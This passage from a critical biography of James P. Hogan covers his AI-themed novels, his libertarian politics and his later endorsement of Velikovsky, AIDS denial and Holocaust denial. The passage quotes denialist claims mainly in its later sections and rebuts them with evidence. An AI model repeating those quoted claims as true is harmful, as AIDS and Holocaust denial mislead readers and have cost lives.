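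This time he adopted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that could happen does happen in some universe. Changing the past therefore no longer erases anybody, which removes the cruelty of *Thrice Upon a Time*. The mission also loses some of its point, because the defeated world of 1975 continues in another universe.

In 1995 Hogan told *Prometheus* that the Oxford physicist David Deutsch had convinced him that the many-worlds interpretation was true. He also cited a poll of nearly a hundred leading physicists in which 71 per cent agreed with it and 13 per cent said "probably". The poll, by the political scientist L. David Raub, is usually quoted as finding 58 per cent yes and 13 per cent maybe. Those add up to 71, so Hogan seems to have counted the maybes twice. His conversation with Deutsch led to another novel on the theme, *Paths to Otherwhere* (1996).

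### Machines that nobody designed

Unlike Spartacus, which got its will to live from programmers, the machines in *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) acquire one without any help. Hogan took the idea from a NASA study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which considered factories that could build copies of themselves on the Moon. In the prologue, set a million years ago, aliens send out such factories to prepare distant planets for settlement. Radiation from an exploding star damages one of the ships, which drifts off course and lands on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. The ship's stored instructions are now faulty, so it makes imperfect copies of itself.

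That is enough to start evolution. Most errors produce a machine that does not work, but occasionally one produces a machine that gathers metal faster or defends its parts better. That machine leaves more copies, which inherit the error. Over many generations the moon fills with machines that behave as if they wanted to survive, because those that behaved otherwise left no descendants. Eventually the moon has forests and animals made of machinery, and intelligent robots called Taloids, who live in something like medieval kingdoms and worship the Lifemaker, who they believe created them.

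In the human plot, an expedition from Earth plans to use the Taloids as slave labour and backs the state most dominated by priests. Karl Zambendorf, a fake psychic on board, finds that the robots take him for a messenger from heaven, and he uses this position to give them commandments against slavery. The plan fails, and humans and Taloids agree to deal as equals. The hero is a fraud who does good by founding a religion, a reversal for a writer so devoted to science.

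The sequel, *The Immortality Option* (1995), began with an editor's mistake. Owen Lock of Ballantine wanted a book about the aliens in the prologue, forgetting that they had died out a million years before the story starts. He noticed the problem only when he reread the novel, after he and Hogan had agreed on the deal. Hogan replied that he had been trying to tell him so, and Lock answered that a resourceful writer would come up with something. Hogan made the aliens expert computer scientists who had stored their own minds as code, which the machines on Titan have been copying ever since. He named Hans Moravec as one of the consultants who gave him valuable help. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would one day be able to transfer their minds into machines.

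### A world made of signals

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Hogan on *Realtime Interrupt* (1995). Hogan gave Minsky a walk-on part as himself and said in an interview that Minsky "helped out a lot." In that interview he did not mention any help from Minsky or Moravec with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, written 16 years earlier.

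The title comes from computing, Hogan's former trade. In a real-time system, an interrupt is a signal that makes the computer suspend its current task and respond to an event. The novel concerns virtual reality without helmets or gloves. The brain receives all its information about the world as nerve signals, including those for joint strain and heartbeat. If a computer supplied the same signals directly, the parts of the brain that interpret them could not distinguish them from the real ones. The computer would also have to intercept the brain's commands to the muscles before they reached the spinal cord, and use them to move a simulated body. Truesdale reports that Minsky, on hearing the scheme, paced his living room and exclaimed, "By God, Hogan, this just might work!"

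Joe Corrigan, who has directed a secret project to build such a world, wakes in a hospital and is told that the project failed, but he is actually inside that world. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Realtime Interrupt*, which finds the book a bit preachy but entertaining, corporate rivals have plotted his downfall, and he must regain control of the computer to free himself and the other subjects. Because the computer controls the senses he uses to test his surroundings, he can only look for places where the imitation is poor.

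### *Mind Matters*

In March 1998 Hogan published a nonfiction survey, *Mind Matters: Exploring the World of Artificial Intelligence*. He had finished most of it before May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The Publishers Weekly review, *Mind Matters* (1998), therefore treats the match as something Hogan only anticipates. The science writer Fred Bortz explains in his own review of the book that Hogan added the result late, with few other changes. The two reviews share most of their wording and are probably by the same person.

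The book covers subjects from Aristotle's logic to the neural networks of the 1990s and includes sample chess games. According to Kirkus Reviews (1998), it also addresses the objections of sceptics such as Roger Penrose. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, relied on Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind must be doing something no program can do. Critics reply that the mathematician can be sure of the statement only if he is sure the rules are consistent, and that people have no such certainty about the rules of their own thinking.

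Hogan paraphrases a remark by Minsky that bears on the same argument. Minsky's point, as Van Cleave (1998) quotes it in *Mind Matters*, a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, is that programmers can make machines use "inconsistent or defective logic", and probably have to if they want smart ones. Gödel's theorem puts no such limit on an inconsistent reasoner. Van Cleave is more interested in what the remark means for common sense, the problem that had defeated HESPER. People get through the day on rough rules that usually work. A machine with rules of that kind could cope with the real world, but might be wrong as often as people are.

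None of the reviewers reports a definite answer from Hogan on whether machines can think. Van Cleave calls his predictions neither wildly optimistic nor pessimistic. According to Kirkus Reviews, his outlook is that computers already surpass experts at some tasks, while humans will probably keep doing others for many decades. He was bolder about how intelligent machines might be made. Towards the end of the book he discusses genetic programming, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps the ones that perform best and breeds new variants from them, much as the damaged factories on Titan do. He suggests that engineers might eventually grow the hardware as well, and call the result a Biologically Reproduced Artificial INtelligence, or BRAIN.

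## Political thrillers, disputed beliefs and critical standing, 1987 to the present

In the late 1980s Hogan's fiction moved from laboratories to spies and elections. In *Endgame Enigma* (1987), the Soviet Union tries to dominate the world with an armed satellite. *The Mirror Maze* (1989) is set in 2000, when a new Constitutional Party has just won the American presidency by promising an amendment to keep government out of trade. Wealthy interests that profit from government favours conspire to destroy the party. Its programme has not yet come into force, so the novel describes the expected benefits only through conversations between characters.

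Hogan did not think he had left science behind, and told Grossberg that science and politics are inseparable because science "gives politics its power". *The Multiplex Man* (1992) makes better use of this idea. Its hero wakes to find that somebody has implanted several personalities in his mind, in a world where the West has become totalitarian and the East is more open. Hogan called the politics "backstage scenery". He told Truesdale that the reversal came from his visits to Poland and the Soviet Union, where he said people knew the official line was a lie and ignored it, whereas most Americans believed what they saw on television.

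Some readers found the politics too prominent. The novelist Mark Tiedemann counted *Inherit the Stars* among his favourite debuts, but in *James Hogan, Troubled In His Stars* he says he gave up when Hogan's hatred of the Soviet Union showed in the prose. He had no love for the Eastern Bloc, but he got bored. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts more of the blame on the writing, saying that most of Hogan's readers shared or accepted his right-wing politics, but that *Endgame Enigma*, with its "leaden flippancy", exposed his awkward style and characters. Without scientists at work on a problem, the books had less to make up for these weaknesses. By 2003, according to Strange Horizons, different Amazon reviewers considered him the best hard SF writer in years, a right-wing dogmatic and "a Libertarian fruitcake".

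### Old worlds reopened

Hogan also returned to the Giants series with *Entoverse* (1991), ten years after the third book. It introduces a world where only magic works, which the Encyclopedia describes as odd for a writer so closely identified with hard SF. The magic has a natural cause, however, because this world developed inside an alien computer. In *Mission to Minerva* (2005), the characters travel to the lost planet Minerva before its destruction and create a history in which it survives. The Encyclopedia questions whether this rescue is fully satisfying, but ranks the series as his best work.

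*Cradle of Saturn* (1999) marks a bigger change. Jupiter throws out a planet-sized body, as Immanuel Velikovsky believed it had once thrown out Venus, and the new body devastates Earth. Scientists on Earth have refused to listen to colonists from Saturn's moons, who say something similar has happened before. In an interview recorded in 2001 (Grossberg, 2023, *The Hogan interview, part 5*), Hogan says he wrote *Inherit the Stars* as an "unquestioning apologist" for the scientific establishment, but had since come to see scientists as "the high priests of our culture".

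### Government, ozone and the climate

Hogan was a libertarian but not an anarchist. He told Truesdale in 1993 that a country needs government to control criminals, deter aggressors and enforce some contracts, and for very little else. He was willing to hear arguments about roads, but he did not think anyone needed "laws backed by guns" to educate children or look after the elderly. He described himself as favoring the goals of the Democrats and the methods of the Republicans. He told Grossberg that he had earlier been a socialist, a communist and "even a bit of a fascist".

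His distrust of government shaped his beliefs about the environment. He told Truesdale that the 1992 Rio summit had given the United Nations power to dictate American environmental policy, and that the real goal of environmental movements was world government. But the climate treaty signed at Rio set no binding emissions limits and gave the UN no authority over American law.

He also doubted the official accounts of ozone loss and global warming. In the introduction to his 2004 book *Kicking the Sacred Cow*, he cites climatologists who said that nothing could be happening to the ozone layer because ultraviolet light at the ground was not increasing. But cloud and haze also affect ultraviolet light, and over most populated regions the ozone loss was only a few per cent. British researchers at Halley, in Antarctica, had measured ozone directly since the 1950s, and by 1984 they found that the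 springtime amount had fallen by about a third. As for warming, the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, a pattern that extra carbon dioxide produces but a brighter Sun would not.

### *Kicking the Sacred Cow*

The introduction, Baen Books' *Engineering and the Truth Fairies*, describes how Hogan lost his faith in scientists. His doubts began with nuclear power, when engineers he knew insisted that the public was hearing untruths, some of them from other scientists. He then noticed that specialists who denounced bad reporting in their own field believed the same newspapers about other fields. In his examples, nuclear engineers exasperated by radiation scares accepted stories about acid rain, and biologists who knew that birds had thrived during the DDT years picketed nuclear plants. These examples are open to dispute (DDT did thin the eggshells of eagles and falcons),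 but Hogan was right that experts are often credulous outside their own subject.

He then made a similar mistake. In one field after another, he found a dissenter's case persuasive and concluded that the majority was protecting a dogma. Hogan (2004) dedicated *Kicking the Sacred Cow* to two of these dissenters, the astronomer Halton Arp, who rejected the usual evidence for the Big Bang, and the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. In the book he also thanked Kent Hovind, a preacher who holds that Earth is a few thousand years old, and S. Fred Singer, a physicist who disputed man-made warming.

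Evolution was a late addition to Hogan's doubts. In 1993 he told Truesdale, "I'm a great believer in evolution", and applied the idea to subjects ranging from the Big Bang to business corporations. By 1999 he was publishing essays against Darwinism. He says in the introduction that he borrowed a creationist book from a library for a laugh. He rejected its scriptural story but found its case against Darwin solid, especially the claim that the fossil record shows the opposite of what the theory predicts.

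Evolutionary theory predicted that an intermediate form between fish and four-legged animals lived about 375 million years ago, so palaeontologists searched rocks of about that age in Arctic Canada. In the summer of 2004, when the book appeared, they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and the beginnings of a wrist. Tiedemann also sees a "profound irony" in Hogan's change of mind, since the plot of *Inherit the Stars* depends on evolutionary biology.

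### Was Venus a comet?

According to the Center for Inquiry (1980), Velikovsky claimed in *Worlds in Collision* (1950) that Jupiter ejected Venus as a comet about 3,500 years ago, and that around 1500 BC the comet grazed Earth and temporarily stopped its rotation. Steven Shapin writes in the London Review of Books that, in Velikovsky's account, edible carbohydrates fell from the comet's tail and fed the Israelites in the desert.

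Hogan defends Velikovsky in *The Modern Medievalism*, an essay on Baen Books' website. He argues that 19th-century geologists adopted gradual change partly for political reasons. In his account, English Tories used Noah's flood to support a divinely ordained monarchy, so liberals such as the lawyer and geologist Charles Lyell wanted a history of the Earth without catastrophes. Scientists inherited this prejudice, he says, and attacked Velikovsky despite his "dazzlingly successful predictions".

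Geologists were indeed slow to accept sudden catastrophes. They changed their minds after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported a thin layer of clay, rich in the metal iridium, laid down when the dinosaurs died out. The layer appears around the world, as it should if a large asteroid hit Earth. A near-collision with Venus in historical times should have left a trace at least as clear. The Greenland ice sheet has unbroken yearly layers going back far beyond 1500 BC. They contain ash and acid from individual volcanic eruptions but no sign of a passing planet.

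Velikovsky's best-known successful prediction was that Venus would be hot. According to a Carleton University course page, he was also right about its thick atmosphere, but wrong about its clouds, which are sulphuric acid rather than hydrocarbons, and about the Moon's craters, which he dated to about 1450 BC but which are billions of years old. The heat gives his theory little support. He expected it because he thought Venus was newly born and still cooling, whereas the astronomer Rupert Wildt had already argued in 1940 that carbon dioxide would trap heat there. Space probes found an atmosphere made almost entirely of carbon dioxide, at about 90 times the pressure of Earth's, which explains a surface temperature of about 460°C whatever the planet's age.

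The origin of Venus is a harder problem for the theory. To escape from Jupiter, an object must leave at about 60 kilometres a second. Venus has a mass of 4.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so ejecting it at that speed would take about 9 × 10³³ joules of kinetic energy. The Sun takes between eight and nine months to produce that much energy, and Jupiter has no known way of releasing it.

### HIV and AIDS

Duesberg's theory did far more harm. The theory, as set out in a 1996 letter in The New York Review of Books, is that HIV is a harmless passenger and that AIDS in America and Europe results from long-term use of recreational drugs and of antiviral drugs such as AZT. Hogan argued for the theory in a 1999 essay, writing that AZT's side effects "look just like AIDS".

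AZT cannot have started the epidemic. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and the United States had recorded more than 25,000 cases by the time its regulators approved the drug in 1987. A 1995 study of British haemophiliacs by Sarah Darby and her colleagues is a good test of the rest of the theory. Haemophiliacs relied on clotting factor from donated blood, and some of it carried HIV. Among men with severe haemophilia who escaped infection, about 8 in 1,000 died each year, the same rate as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by 1991–92. Both groups had the same illness and the same kind of treatment, so recreational drugs are not a plausible explanation for a tenfold difference. Skeptic's *The AIDS Heresies* reviewed further evidence from epidemiology and animal experiments in answer to Duesberg.

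In 1996 doctors began to prescribe combinations of antiviral drugs, including protease inhibitors, which were designed to block an enzyme that HIV needs. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997, seven years before Hogan's book came out. They should have risen if antiviral drugs caused AIDS.

In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki took the dissenters seriously and his government held back treatment. Harvard researchers estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths. Coleman and Cypher's *The digital rhetorics of AIDS denialist networked publics* concludes that online AIDS denialist communities encourage behaviour that leads to avoidable infections and early deaths. In *Kicking the Sacred Cow*, Hogan thanks, among others, Christine Maggiore, an HIV-positive campaigner who refused antiviral treatment. The Los Angeles coroner attributed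 her three-year-old daughter's death in 2005 to AIDS-related pneumonia, and Maggiore died of pneumonia in 2008. Hogan was a minor voice among the dissenters, but a commenter on Tiedemann's post says he decided not to spend another cent on Hogan because of his AIDS denial.

### Holocaust denial

In February 2006 an Austrian court sentenced the British writer David Irving to three years in prison. *Denying Holocaust deniers a voice* quotes the BBC's 20 February report that Irving had pleaded guilty to denying the Holocaust. Two days later Hogan posted a commentary on his website, "Free-Speech Hypocrisy", that went well beyond Irving's right to speak. He wrote that he found the work of two other deniers, Arthur Butz and Mark Weber, "more scholarly, scientific, and convincing" than the history written by the victors.

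The denial is false. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and much of the proof comes from the murderers' own records. In January 1943 an SS officer, Hermann Höfle, reported by radio that 1,274,166 Jews had been delivered to four camps in occupied Poland by the end of 1942. British codebreakers intercepted the message, and historians published it in 2001, five years before Hogan's commentary.

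Hogan presented his position as a defence of free inquiry. A person can oppose prison sentences for speech without believing the speaker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe must embrace true free speech* defends Irving's right to publish but calls what he publishes "weasel words". Irving's claims had also had a full and open hearing in the libel case he brought in London, where historians examined his use of the evidence in detail and the judge found him in 2000 to be "an anti-Semite and an active Holocaust denier".

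Neither of the men Hogan praised had much scholarly authority on the Holocaust. ADL's *Arthur Butz* notes that Butz taught electrical engineering and that other deniers used his university post to lend weight to his book. Weber ran the Institute for Historical Review, a denial organization. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Holocaust denial movement rocked infighting* reports that in 2009 he conceded that the movement had had "little success" and urged it to concentrate on fighting Jewish influence.

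Hogan repeated his views in March 2010 in "Here's To You, Ernst Zundel: A Lonely Voice of Courage". Zündel had just left a German prison after serving five years for inciting racial hatred. He had spent decades distributing neo-Nazi material and, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Leading Holocaust Denier Leaves German Prison* (2010), had co-written a book called *The Hitler We Loved and Why*. Hogan called him a victim of "today's European gulag" and wrote that the accepted history of the Holocaust contains claims that "defy common sense and often physical possibility".

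Daily Kos' *Books So Bad They're Good*, a 2022 post on the site's community pages, says that Hogan called the Holocaust a hoax. In the words it quotes, Hogan does not go quite that far, but he sides with the deniers on the evidence. Anders Monsen, who had interviewed Hogan and liked him, called the discovery of Hogan's views uncomfortable in Prometheus' *RIP, James P. Hogan* (2010). He objected that Hogan had ranked two controversial writers above first-hand accounts, decades of historical work and "vast volumes of archival material". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Hogan maintained his arguments even in conversation with Holocaust survivors, and that the arguments "were abhorrent then, and remain so".

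In the introduction to *Kicking the Sacred Cow*, Hogan writes that people may deceive themselves and their followers for a time, but that "you can't fool reality", because an aircraft with a faulty design stays on the ground. This rule should have stopped him, but he applied it strictly to the majority view in each field and hardly at all to its opponents. He also gave considerable weight to how people behaved. When biologists reacted furiously to his questions, or Duesberg lost his funding, he took it as a sign that the establishment had something to hide, but people also get angry at claims that are false or cruel. He had trained in engineering, where a bad design soon fails in front of its designer, whereas someone who is wrong about the events of 1942 has to read the documents to find out.

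### Awards and Japan

Hogan won five awards for individual novels:

| Year | Award | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Seiun, best translated novel | *Inherit the Stars* |
| 1982 | Seiun, best translated novel | *The Genesis Machine* |
| 1983 | Prometheus | *Voyage from Yesteryear* |
| 1993 | Prometheus | *The Multiplex Man* |
| 1994 | Seiun, best translated novel | *Entoverse* |

Monsen counts eleven Hogan novels among the nominees for the Prometheus Award. *The Mirror Maze* was a finalist in 1990 and *Cradle of Saturn* in 2000, although one of Grossberg's headlines lists *The Mirror Maze* as a winner. Japanese fans evidently did not share the Encyclopedia's low opinion of *Entoverse*.

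Hogan's work was received most warmly in Japan. According to an Anime News Network obituary, which Hoodoo (2010) copied to a Usenet group, Tokyo Sogensha published *Inherit the Stars* in 1980 and it became a hit. Its admirers included members of Studio Nue, who later created the animated series *The Super Dimension Fortress Macross*. Other series, including *Mobile Suit Zeta Gundam*, borrowed the novel's title. The obituary also claims that Hogan influenced the themes of several anime, which is harder to verify than a borrowed title.

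Yukinobu Hoshino adapted *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* as a manga in 1993. After Hogan's death, Hoshino also adapted *Inherit the Stars*, and that manga won the Seiun Award for comics in 2013. Tokyo Sogensha published a Japanese translation of *Mission to Minerva* in 2024, almost twenty years after the original.

### After 2010

Hogan died at his home near Lough Gill, in the north-west of Ireland, aged 69. The date usually given for his death, 12 July 2010, is the day his body was found, according to the Encyclopedia. Locus first reported the cause as undetermined, and later accounts give heart failure. *RIP James P. Hogan* (2010), a tribute from the American science fiction writers' association SFWA, gives his birth year as 1940, but other sources consistently give 1941. His last novel, *Migration*, had come out that May.

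The Daily Kos post says his views seriously damaged his career but gives no sales figures. The fan encyclopedia Fancyclopedia lists convention honours for him almost every year from 1979 to 2002, two in 2005 and three in 2006, the year of the Irving commentary, and none afterwards. Monsen says several conventions had booked him as a guest for 2010, so the lack of later listings may not mean that organizers had stopped inviting him. Baen Books also kept publishing him, and reissued six of his novels in three omnibus volumes in 2014 and 2015.

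Later accounts differ mainly in what they mention. Grossberg's 2023 introduction praises a "maverick thinker" whose books are nearly all in print and leaves out the Holocaust denial. Fancyclopedia mentions "a deplorable taste for nutty pseudo-science and Holocaust denial" in one sentence and devotes most of its page to his conventions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (entry revised October 2025) has the fullest assessment. It praises his sense of how scientists think but calls his prose difficult to read at times. It makes an exception among the late books for *Echoes of an Alien Sky* (2007), citing the gravitas of its picture of a ruined Earth. Tiedemann, who had enjoyed both the early novels and Hogan's company, wrote that "the work was one thing, the man something else", but doubted he would bother to read another of the books.
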